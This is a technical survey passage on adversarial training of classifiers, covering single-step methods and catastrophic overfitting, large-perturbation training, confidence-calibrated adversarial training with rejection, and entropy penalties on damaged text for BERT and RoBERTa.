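$$x' = x + \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x + \eta, y))\big)$$

N-FGSM, the method from *Make Some Noise*, drops the clipping and draws the noise from a wider range, −k to k:

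$$x' = x + \eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x + \eta, y))$$

N-FGSM sets α to ε and k to 2ε by default. Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels, the noise raises a pixel by 6 and the gradient step adds 8. N-FGSM keeps the total of 14. RS-FGSM with the same α clips it to 8, so the gradient step contributes only 2. Clipping makes the perturbation more like pure noise, and it lowered robust accuracy in the tests reported in *Make Some Noise*.

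N-FGSM can change a pixel by up to 3ε. If the noise is unrelated to the gradient's sign, the perturbation's L2 norm is typically about 1.5 times that of a plain gradient-sign step. The gradient step is still ε and all the extra length comes from noise, so N-FGSM is an imperfect example of a larger adversarial step.

The noise makes a large difference at larger perturbation limits. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 6/255, plain FGSM and N-FGSM did about equally well against AutoAttack, at 54.0% and 53.9%. Plain FGSM scored 0% at both 8/255 and 16/255, while N-FGSM scored 44.4% and 19.0%. N-FGSM's success with longer perturbations counts against an earlier theory that a random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbation, which keeps it in the region where the loss is nearly linear. *Make Some Noise* suggests instead that strong noise smooths the loss during training, and plots of the trained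 networks' loss look nearly linear.

A supplementary test varied the training step more directly, setting ε to 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255 in training while keeping the limit of the test-time attack at 8/255. The table gives percentage accuracy under 50-step PGD, with clean accuracy in brackets. GradAlign is a single-step method that penalises differences between gradients at nearby points and needs about three times as much computation as FGSM.

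| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 46.1 (84.1) | 0.0 (65.2) | 0.0 (76.7) |
| N-FGSM | 48.1 (80.6) | 50.2 (71.5) | 46.5 (63.2) |
| GradAlign | 48.1 (81.9) | 50.6 (73.3) | 46.7 (61.3) |

RS-FGSM collapsed at 12/255. The other two methods did not, but they gained only about two points of robust accuracy at 12/255 and lost about nine points of clean accuracy. At 16/255 they were worse on both measures than at 8/255. A larger step with the original label lowered clean accuracy even when training did not collapse, whereas RCAD's larger step came with a small gain. The comparison is loose because N-FGSM trains only on perturbed images, while RCAD keeps the ordinary loss on clean ones.

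### Multi-step training that never gets started

A multi-step attack is much less likely to cause catastrophic overfitting, but training can fail from the start if the perturbation limit ε is large. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, trained a small network on MNIST against PGD. When ε was above about 0.35, the loss on perturbed training images barely fell. Changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate didn't help, and they found the same problem on CIFAR-10.

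Their remedy was to start from a network that had already trained at a smaller limit. They took MNIST weights from training at 0.3 and continued for five epochs at 0.4. Accuracy under attack at 0.4 reached 90%, compared with 15% for a network trained only at 0.3, and clean accuracy was 98% for both. Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not work. The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, show a much higher price:

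| Training limit | Clean | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 | Attack at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 only | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

To explain why starting from robust weights helped, Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the loss along a straight line from the starting weights to the final weights. With random starting weights, the curve was bowl-shaped for small ε but not for large ε, so gradient descent might not reach a good solution. With robust starting weights, it was nearly bowl-shaped even for a large ε. Raising ε gradually from zero also worked on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10.

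Training at 16/255 doesn't always fail. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues report that a network trained with PGD at 16/255 reached 64.9% clean accuracy and 26.7% accuracy under a strong attack at the same limit. They also tested the two-stage method, which scored 80.7% and 17.8%, about the same as PGD training at 8/255 (79.4% and 18.2%). The benefit on CIFAR-10 may therefore depend heavily on the training settings.

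Multi-step training can also overfit to the attack it uses. Shaeiri and colleagues continued training an MNIST network at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every digit uniformly grey and no classifier should beat guessing. The network's accuracy was 80% under the attack used in training, but it fell to 30% when the attack took more, smaller steps, and to between 14% and 20% when the attack used raw gradients instead of their signs.

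### When the label no longer fits

A large perturbation can also change what a person sees. Addepalli and colleagues show a picture of a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255, but training still uses the label "frog". They blame this conflict for the loss of clean accuracy at large perturbation limits. With PGD training, clean accuracy fell from 81.1% at 8/255 to 64.9% at 16/255.

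Their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, raises the limit gradually during training. For most of that time it trains the network to make the same prediction for the perturbed image as for the clean one. Once the limit reaches three quarters of its final value, training alternates between two adjustments:

- **Adjusting the target.** The method attacks the image with a reference limit and then scales the perturbation back to the current one. The target is a mixture of the network's predictions for the clean image and for the image before scaling back. If those predictions give frog 0.9 and 0.3, an equal mixture gives it 0.6.
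- **Adjusting the attack.** The attack raises the loss but pays a penalty for changing the image's appearance, as measured by a neural network. The perturbed image is then more likely to keep its original content, and the target is the prediction for the clean image.

On CIFAR-10, the full method had an accuracy of 80.2% on clean images, 51.4% under attack at 8/255 and 22.7% at 16/255. Without either adjustment, the figures were 77.2%, 50.5% and 24.9%. The adjustments raised clean accuracy by three points but lowered accuracy under the largest attack by about two. The drop would make sense if some of those attacked images had become ambiguous, since a network that keeps predicting the original label scores better on them. The mixed target also moves the method partway towards lowering confidence.

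### Stopping at the decision boundary

*Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations* (Pagliardini, Manunza et al., 2022) keeps the original label but chooses perturbations that increase predictive entropy instead of cross-entropy loss. The loss keeps growing after the input crosses the decision boundary, whereas entropy peaks at the boundary when there are two labels. If the input passes that peak, further steps move it back, so ε can be large without every input moving that far. ME-ADA also uses entropy to choose its perturbations, but adds the entropy to the loss.

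The two-feature classifier from the previous section shows the difference. There, a loss-driven step of 2 took the input well past the boundary, and training on it with the original label cut the true feature's weight by 53% and the noise weight by 83%. With the same limit, an uncertainty-driven attack made of small steps stops near (0.12, −0.16), where both labels have a probability of one half. The same update then raises the true weight by 7.5% and cuts the noise weight by 13%. (This calculation, like the earlier ones, is not from a published paper.)

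Pagliardini and colleagues also analyse two classes on a line. If the classes are at −1 and 1, a loss-driven step of 1.5 moves them to 0.5 and −0.5, so they swap sides. A classifier that fits the perturbed points then mislabels every original point. Uncertainty-driven training avoids the swap and, on average, moves the boundary towards the midpoint. The proof relies on a simplified training rule that places each new boundary at random between the two perturbed points, so it is weak evidence about deep networks.

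The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with data augmentation. For each attack, it shows the network with the best average robustness across the two test limits.

| Training attack | Training ε | Clean | Attack at 0.01 | Attack at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-driven PGD | 0.03 | 83.8 | 72.9 | 47.6 |
| Uncertainty-driven PGD | 0.08 | 87.5 | 76.9 | 37.1 |

Training with the uncertainty-driven attack tolerated a much larger ε and gave better clean accuracy, but the network was ten points worse against the stronger attack. An attack that stops at the boundary trains the network less on the most damaging inputs. It also ignores the label, so when there are only two labels, it moves a misclassified input back towards the correct side of the boundary and makes it easier to classify.

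Pagliardini and colleagues trained a network on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and perturbed its hidden layer instead of the pixels. Clean accuracy was 48.2% with ordinary training, 37.3% with loss-driven perturbations and 52.5% with uncertainty-driven ones. RCAD also helps most when data are scarce, but the gain here came from training that still raised confidence in the original label. Where the perturbation ends therefore matters a lot, even when the update stays the same.

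### Explanations and remedies from 2025 and 2026

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, link the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. The sign function gives every pixel the same step, so it distorts such gradients most. For $d$ pixel values, the cosine similarity between a gradient $g$ and its sign is

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert_1}{\lVert g \rVert_2 \sqrt{d}}$$

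The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is 1 when all the gradient's entries are equally large. For the four-pixel gradient (0.44, −0.10, 0.02, 0.02) it is 0.64, an angle of about 50 degrees. The method gives pixels with small gradients a smaller step, and shrinks the step more when the gradient is concentrated. On ImageNet at 6/255, the method reached 19.8% robust accuracy, compared with 17.1% for N-FGSM and 0.08% for plain FGSM.

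This method also shortens the perturbation, which could explain part of its success. Short perturbations could also help explain why they saw no collapse when training under the L2 norm. Their L2 limit was 32/255, or 0.13, whereas a gradient-sign step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 1.74. *Make Some Noise* reports that L2 training does collapse when the perturbations are much longer than usual.

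Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network output a particular label. They argue that single-step perturbations carry a pattern for each class and that the network learns to classify by it, much as in label leaking. To test this, they added a training term that favours perturbations unlike the average for their class. Random-start training at 16/255 then ended with 34.0% accuracy under 10-step PGD instead of 0%, which is good evidence that these class patterns contribute to the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that collapsed networks almost completely stop using features that several classes share, though this could equally be a result of the collapse or a cause.

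Pan instead compares the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights. Moving from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness, so training has little tendency to reverse the change. Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. But a reset was triggered in only one of the four runs that allowed it, and Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The remedy also fails with plain FGSM, because the average eventually drifts too.

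Teymourian and colleagues adjust the step size during training. Their method, SORA, compares the gradient before the step with the gradient after it, which training computes anyway. The step is

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1 - v}\right)$$

where $v$ is close to 1 if the loss is nearly linear and falls as it bends. (If $v$ reaches 1, the step is 2ε.) At ε = 8/255, the method takes the maximum of 16/255 when $v$ is above about 0.68, and about 5/255 when $v$ is 0. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and this value. On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the maximum for almost the whole run, so large steps were safe there. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept readjusting the step and reached 35.5% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM scored only 1.9%.

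Removing the adaptive step cut SORA's accuracy under 10-step PGD on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random variation between pixels cut it only to 45.4%. On this dataset, choosing a suitable step size mattered far more than varying it at random, although both are important in the theory of epsilon overfitting.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast methods using the same architecture, data and training schedule. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, along with Pan's later result under the same protocol. NuAT is a single-step method that penalises differences between the scores for clean and perturbed images.

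| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 32 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 49 minutes |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 63 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero here because Pan and Yao keep the weights with the best validation accuracy under PGD, and those weights can come from before a collapse. The best single-step methods now nearly match multi-step training in about half the time. Pan and Yao also apply label smoothing of 0.4 to every method. With ten classes and the usual formula, this sets the target for the original label to 0.64, so the networks are not trained towards full confidence.

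## Confidence-calibrated adversarial training: a small step with lowered confidence

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), by Stutz and colleagues, lowers the target confidence in the correct label according to how far the attack has moved the image, whereas label smoothing lowers it by the same amount for every training image. CCAT uses the same perturbation limit as standard adversarial training, but at that limit its target gives every label the same probability. The trained network can reject any image on which its confidence is low, so, unlike in standard adversarial training, it doesn't have to label attacked images correctly.

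### A target that depends on distance

If the attack changes an image with label $y$ by δ, the training target is

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + \big(1 - \lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

Here $\mathrm{onehot}(y)$ gives all the probability to the original label, $K$ is the number of labels, ε is the training limit and ρ sets how quickly the target becomes uniform as the perturbation grows. Stutz and colleagues use ρ = 10, so for a perturbation half the size of the limit, λ is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. With ten labels, the original label's target is then 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1, or 0.101, hardly more than the 0.100 for each of the others.

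| Largest pixel change, as a share of ε | λ | Target for the original label | Target for each other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 20% | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.089 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

With ρ = 1, the original label would still have a target of 0.55 at half the limit. On CIFAR-10, raising ρ from 1 to 10 cut the error under attack after rejection from 72.4% to 63.0%, while clean error rose only from 9.7% to 10.1%.

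Half of each training batch is clean images with their ordinary labels. Without them, the network could nearly meet its targets by predicting with low confidence on every image.

The loss is cross-entropy with the softened target, so its push on each score is the target minus the model's probability. Suppose the perturbed chicken picture is at the limit, where the target for each of the three labels is 0.33, and the model gives cat a probability of 0.90. The push on the cat score is then 0.33 − 0.90, or −0.57. Relative to the clean loss, this is about 110 times as strong as the push from RCAD's entropy term. Unlike RCAD's push, it also grows as the model's probability for the wrong label rises.

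### Training on confident mistakes

Standard PGD lowers the probability of the original label. This makes it a poor attack on a classifier that can reject, because several wrong labels may end up sharing the probability. CCAT's training attack instead looks for the perturbation that gives some wrong label the highest probability:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;\max_{k \ne y}\; f_k(x + \delta)$$

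where $f_k$ is the probability of label $k$. Suppose one perturbation of the chicken picture gives probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.05 for chicken and 0.45 for dog, and another gives 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The first has the higher loss, 3.00 against 2.30, so it is the better result by the standard of PGD. But a classifier that rejects everything below a confidence of 0.6 would reject the first image and accept the second.

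The attack takes 40 steps during training and starts either at the image itself or at a random point within the limit. After each step it checks whether the highest wrong-label probability has risen. If not, it cancels the step and continues with a smaller one.

### The rejection rule

Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold using 1,000 held-out clean images, and no attacked ones, so that at most 1% are wrongly rejected. On SVHN, the threshold is about 0.6. They set a threshold for networks from standard adversarial training in the same way, so both kinds of network can reject inputs.

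An image counts as an error if the model mislabels its clean or attacked version with confidence above the threshold. The error rate is the number of such images divided by the number of images for which the model's confidence is above the threshold on at least one version.

Before CCAT, *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (2017) reported that rejecting low-confidence inputs significantly reduced successful attacks on adversarially trained networks while retaining most natural images. CCAT goes further by training the network to produce the confidence gap that thresholding requires.

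*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) objects that CCAT calibrates the probability of the true label, whereas the threshold applies to the highest probability, which may belong to a wrong label. The objection is only partly right, because CCAT's target covers every label. At the limit, the loss penalises a probability of 0.80 for a wrong label even if the true label has exactly its target of 0.10. But a network may miss its targets on new images, and an attacker will look for perturbations that make it do so.

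### Results against standard adversarial training

The training limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255. For the tests, Stutz and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each dataset with a range of methods, some with up to 50 random starts and others with up to 5,000 steps. For each image they kept the most confident mistake that any attack found.

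The table gives the error after rejection in per cent. "Standard" means standard adversarial training with half clean images, as in CCAT. Where a row gives two limits, the first is for MNIST and the second for the other datasets.

| Test | MNIST, standard | MNIST, CCAT | SVHN, standard | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, training limit | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
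| L∞, 0.4 or 0.06 | 100.0 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| L2, 3 or 2 | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| L1, 18 or 24 | 24.6 | 1.8 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| L0, 15 or 10 | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Noise, share accepted | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

Against the kind of attack used in training, CCAT did better on SVHN and worse on the other two datasets. Its advantage was much larger against attacks in other norms. On CIFAR-10 it had a lower error than a network trained directly on L1 and L2 attacks, though with smaller perturbation limits (58.8% against 68.6% for L1, and 52.2% against 88.5% for L2). It gained almost nothing against larger max-norm perturbations on CIFAR-10.

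The bottom row covers inputs with no valid label. The attack starts from random noise and changes it to make the network as confident as possible. CCAT rejected every such image, while standard adversarial training accepted at least three quarters of them.

Stutz and colleagues explain these results by how the predictions learned in each kind of training extend beyond the perturbation limit. High confidence in one label cannot extend far, because the image should eventually belong to another class. An even spread of probability across the classes, however, is a reasonable prediction almost anywhere away from the data. They illustrate this by gradually blending a handwritten 2 into a 7. CCAT's prediction soon becomes even and stays so until the blend is close to a 7, while the standard network is confident throughout.

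Nearly all of CCAT's protection comes from rejecting low-confidence images. If the network has to label every image, CCAT's error under attacks at the perturbation limit used in training is 91.0% on SVHN and 95.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.9% and 61.3% for standard adversarial training.

One control comes close to isolating the effect of the update's direction, a comparison missing from the RCAD experiments. It uses CCAT's attack and perturbation limit but keeps the original label as the target. The table gives the percentage error on clean examples without rejection, and after rejection under CCAT's own attack at the perturbation limit used in training.

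| Training | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, original label | 3.4 | 54.9 | 16.6 | 60.9 |
| CCAT's attack, original label | 3.7 | 52.5 | 16.1 | 61.5 |
| CCAT's attack, CCAT's target | 2.9 | 38.5 | 10.1 | 63.0 |

Changing the attack made little difference, but changing the target cut the error under attack by 14 points on SVHN and the clean error by six points on CIFAR-10. At a small step, lowering confidence reduced clean accuracy much less than raising confidence in the original label did. The control has no results for other norms, where CCAT's advantage was largest.

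### The cost on clean images

CCAT is still less accurate than ordinary training on CIFAR-10, with a clean error of 10.1% against 8.3%. It does slightly better on the easier datasets, with 0.3% against 0.4% on MNIST and 2.9% against 3.6% on SVHN. The threshold also leaves some correctly classified images without a label.

Rejection also removes some mistakes, but the size of this benefit on CIFAR-10 is unclear because the paper gives CCAT's clean error after rejection as 6.7% in one table and 8.7% in another. The higher figure fits better with the paper's separate counts of successful attacks. It would also make CCAT's error higher than that of ordinary training, which was 7.4% with its own threshold.

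### Why a small step can work here

The linear theory behind RCAD predicts that lowering confidence after a small step makes the classifier rely more on noise, which makes it less accurate on new clean inputs. CCAT depends instead on a difference in confidence between clean and attacked images. Losing useful evidence on attacked images matters little as long as CCAT rejects them.

"Small" also means different things in the two cases. In the linear example, the harm occurs while the perturbed input is still on the correct side of the decision boundary. A change of 0.03 per pixel is hard to see, but it is enough to make an ordinarily trained network mislabel almost every CIFAR-10 image, and CCAT's attack searches for such mistakes. Even after training, over 90% of attacked images get the wrong label on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Most perturbed training images have therefore probably crossed the boundary,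 where lowering confidence also moves probability back towards the original label.

A linear classifier cannot fit the target. To be 99% confident at an image and undecided at a distance of 0.1, a linear two-label classifier needs a weight vector of length 46. At a distance of 0.2 in the same direction, it would then be 99% confident in the wrong label. A deep network can be confident close to its training images and undecided farther away in every direction.

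Stutz and colleagues prove with an example that this flexibility can improve accuracy. The example has two inputs with different labels, exactly ε apart, so an attack can turn either into the other. Standard adversarial training therefore trains the model towards both labels at both inputs. If 70% of the data are at the first input, the best the model can do is predict the first input's label everywhere, for an error of 30%. CCAT's target at distance ε is split evenly between the labels, so the perturbed inputs favour neither label and the clean ones determine the prediction. Its error is zero, with a confidence of 85% at the first input and 65% at the second. The example is artificial, but it shows how lowering confidence avoids the conflict created by keeping the original label.

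### A stronger attack on rejecting classifiers

In the original tests on SVHN, the best single attack gave CCAT an error of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each image across all attacks raised this to 39.1%. For standard adversarial training the two figures were much closer, at 52.1% and 56.0%. With one attack that started from the image itself, CCAT's error rose from 5.0% after 200 steps to 22.8% after 1,000. Stutz and colleagues concluded that CCAT is harder to attack, but the same pattern would appear if the attacks had not yet found the worst perturbations.

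Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, trained CCAT networks by the original recipe and tested them with both the original attack and a new one. They showed that the original attack had missed some of the networks' most confident mistakes. It follows whichever wrong label currently has the highest probability. The new attack runs a separate search for each wrong label, repeats it with several step sizes and starting points, and keeps the most confident mistake.

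The table gives accuracy in per cent. Here rejecting an attacked image counts as correct, and rejecting a clean one counts as an error. The last two columns combine the new attack with AutoAttack. "Standard" again means adversarial training with a confidence threshold.

| Dataset and limit | CCAT, original attack | CCAT, new attack | CCAT, combined | Standard, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 91.6 |
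| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 0.0 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 46.1 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 10.5 |

CCAT keeps its large advantage on MNIST at a limit of 0.4. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 it no longer beats standard adversarial training at either limit, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it is 22 points behind. On these two datasets, the CCAT networks used a stricter threshold than in the original tests, which rejects about 5% of correctly classified clean images instead of 1%. This makes it harder for mistakes to pass, so a lenient threshold does not explain the weaker results.

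CCAT also keeps its advantage on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it correctly labelled 93.2% of the clean images it accepted and rejected 9.1% of all clean images. Standard adversarial training correctly labelled 90.6% of those it accepted and rejected 13.0% of the total.

Chen and colleagues used only max-norm attacks, so they did not retest CCAT's results for other norms or for noise. The original tests in those other norms used much the same search as the original max-norm tests, so CCAT's true error in those norms may be higher than published.

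Their own defence rejects an image if a small PGD attack on it changes the predicted label. It needs an adversarially trained network and some extra computation for every test image, but no training for low confidence. With the same kind of base network as in the "standard" column, it reached 56.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 90.4% on MNIST at 0.4, beating CCAT even where CCAT had kept its advantage.

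### Rejecting images that keep their labels

Counting every rejection of an attacked image as a success hides how often the classifier could have given the right answer. For 99.3% of MNIST test digits, Chen and colleagues found a perturbation of at most 0.02 that CCAT rejects. This is unsurprising because, at 0.02 with a limit of 0.3, λ has already fallen to 0.50 and the training target for the correct digit is only 0.55.

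They therefore also ran tests in which rejecting a very small perturbation counts as an error. When this rule covered perturbations of up to 5% of the limit, CCAT failed on 92.6% of MNIST digits at a limit of 0.3 and on every CIFAR-10 image at a limit of 8/255. Standard adversarial training with a threshold failed on 8.5% of the MNIST digits and 50.1% of the CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, 5% of the limit is less than half a brightness level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record.

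Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, found the same behaviour with an attack that was not designed to cause rejection. They perturbed MNIST digits by up to 0.05, using another network's gradients. CCAT labelled 91.2% of these digits correctly without a confidence threshold, but rejected all of them with a threshold of 0.3. Their own method, which combines 16 networks and corrects some of the networks' errors, labelled 97.6% correctly and 1.6% wrongly at its most permissive setting.

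The same threshold worked very well on images with no valid label. CCAT rejected all the random noise images and 99.5% of the pictures in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs, but only 0.1% of clean digits. An attack did not produce the noise or clothing images, so this result measures how CCAT handles unfamiliar inputs and does not measure security. Together, the tests suggest that CCAT is good at recognising images unlike its training data but sets the boundary for rejection far too close to the training images.

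### Evaluations from 2026

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six adversarial training methods as classifiers that can reject inputs, but did not include CCAT. Methods that were more accurate under attack were not reliably less confident in their mistakes. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of size 8/255, three strong methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images while keeping the risk of error at 5%.

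Their own method trains the network to keep its prediction for an attacked image close to its prediction for the clean one. CCAT does nearly the reverse, teaching the network to change from a confident prediction to an even one. The new method averaged 71.8% accuracy over clean and attacked images, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method by this measure, and ranked its mistakes better by uncertainty. But the main test was AutoAttack, which searches for wrong labels and not specifically for confident ones. This difference mattered in the 2023 tests by Chen and colleagues, where one version of their defence had an accuracy on SVHN of 64.2% under AutoAttack and 56.7% under an attack aimed at its rejection rule.

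Targeting the rejection rule can also weaken an attack. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that ordinary PGD raises confidence so much that confidence separates clean from attacked images worse than chance. A score based on how stable the prediction is under small changes did better against ordinary PGD. When the attack was also optimised for stable predictions, at 8/255, the score ranked a random clean image as more stable than a random attacked one only 5% of the time, but only 9% of those attacks still changed the label. CCAT's threshold did not weaken the attack as much, since the stronger attack reduced CCAT's accuracy to 8.8% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

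## Lowering confidence on damaged text and on noise: does the effect carry over?

CCAT rejected random noise and pictures of clothing, although its training images were all handwritten digits. Low confidence learned on one kind of input can carry over to another, but experiments on text and images show that it often doesn't. These experiments measure two different outcomes: how well the model's uncertainty separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones (detection), and how often the model is right on unfamiliar inputs that have a correct answer, such as questions about a new type of document (accuracy).

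### Question answering on damaged text

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested both outcomes with two language models, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. They trained the models on SQuAD 1.1, a set of more than 100,000 questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. The model marks where the answer starts and ends. They damaged the inputs in four ways:

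- deleting all function words, such as "the" and "at"
- deleting the question
- shuffling the words within each sentence, but keeping the answer intact
- shuffling the order of the sentences

The training objective rewards high predictive entropy on the damaged input, in the same form as RCAD (Setlur et al.), but a fixed rule, rather than the model's gradient, determines the perturbation. This entropy is the sum of the entropies of the start-position and end-position predictions. With up to 384 positions for each, the sum is at most 2 × log 384, or 11.9.

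Ordinary models answered questions about damaged text better than people did. On passages with shuffled sentences, RoBERTa scored 87.3 out of 100 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, while human annotators scored 53.2. With function words deleted, RoBERTa scored 61.0 and the annotators 28.1. Shinoda and colleagues concluded that the models were not using features that people need for reading, and hoped that lowering the models' confidence on damaged text would make them use those features.

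The table gives RoBERTa's entropy on each kind of damage after training on each kind.

| Damage used in training | Function words deleted | Question deleted | Words shuffled | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.17 | 8.29 | 2.76 | 1.45 |
| Function words deleted | 11.9 | 9.05 | 11.89 | 1.44 |
| Question deleted | 2.94 | 11.9 | 2.59 | 1.42 |
| Words shuffled | 8.95 | 8.51 | 11.9 | 2.38 |
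| Sentences shuffled | 2.27 | 9.08 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| All four | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 |

Training on each kind of damage raised entropy to the maximum on that kind, but the effect did not consistently carry over to the others. Training on deleted questions did not raise entropy on the other three. Training on deleted function words raised entropy on shuffled words, and vice versa, perhaps because both kinds of damage break the grammar of a sentence. Training on shuffled sentences raised entropy on shuffled words to the maximum, but training on shuffled words had little effect on shuffled sentences.

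Training on all four kinds at once solved this problem for RoBERTa without lowering its F1 score on undamaged SQuAD questions. BERT learned three of the four but stayed confident on shuffled sentences, with an entropy of 1.47. Tuning had selected a very small weight for that entropy term, and BERT's scores on original and shuffled passages rose and fell together, which suggests it could hardly distinguish the two.

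### No gain in accuracy on other datasets

Shinoda and colleagues then tested the models on five question-answering datasets from other sources. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model and damage used in training | SearchQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 27.3 | 60.6 | 59.1 | 55.8 | 58.5 |
| BERT, all four | 28.0 | 60.7 | 56.9 | 55.3 | 57.9 |
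| RoBERTa, none | 30.7 | 66.5 | 61.8 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| RoBERTa, sentences shuffled | 28.6 | 66.2 | 17.5 | 64.7 | 61.4 |
| RoBERTa, all four | 14.4 | 66.5 | 25.3 | 63.6 | 60.6 |

Most scores barely moved, but RoBERTa's fell by more than half on SearchQA and Natural Questions. Robustness to misleading sentences added to the passage did not improve either. On the harder of two such tests, RoBERTa scored 62.6 after ordinary training and 61.9 after training on all four kinds of damage.

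Their explanation is that text with shuffled words or no function words does not occur in real datasets, so training on it need not help with real passages. This accounts for the missing gain but not for RoBERTa's large losses. The losses would make sense if the model had become unsure about some undamaged passages because they resembled shuffled ones. Measuring entropy on the new datasets would settle the question, but Shinoda and colleagues report only F1 scores there.

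The argument behind the method also has a gap, because a model can meet the objective by learning to recognise damaged text, without changing how it finds answers. The objective widens the difference between the model's confidence in its answer on the original text and on the damaged text. Shinoda and colleagues expected this to make the model rely on whatever the damage removes, such as word order, but BERT's results are consistent with it learning to recognise damage instead. After training on all four kinds of damage, its entropy with function words deleted was at the maximum, yet its top answers still had an F1 score of 31.1. The probabilities had become almost even, but their ranking still held much of the information about the answer.

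Maximum entropy is also too extreme a target for some of these inputs. People scored 53.2 on shuffled sentences, so many of the questions were still answerable, and spreading probability evenly over every position in the passage is wrong for those questions.

### Transfer between kinds of word salad

In an earlier study, *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) found a similar pattern in other language tasks. They made text meaningless in nine ways, including sorting the words alphabetically and deleting the half that mattered least to the model. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When the words of the second sentence were sorted alphabetically, RoBERTa kept its original prediction for 79% of examples, with about 95% confidence.

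A model trained with an entropy term for all nine kinds identified 89.2% of the meaningless examples, compared with 58.0% for an ordinarily trained model, when both used a confidence threshold. Lowering confidence on ordinary text did not have this effect. Label smoothing nearly halved the model's calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy), but the model kept its predictions on reordered text about as often as before (81.9% against 82.4%).

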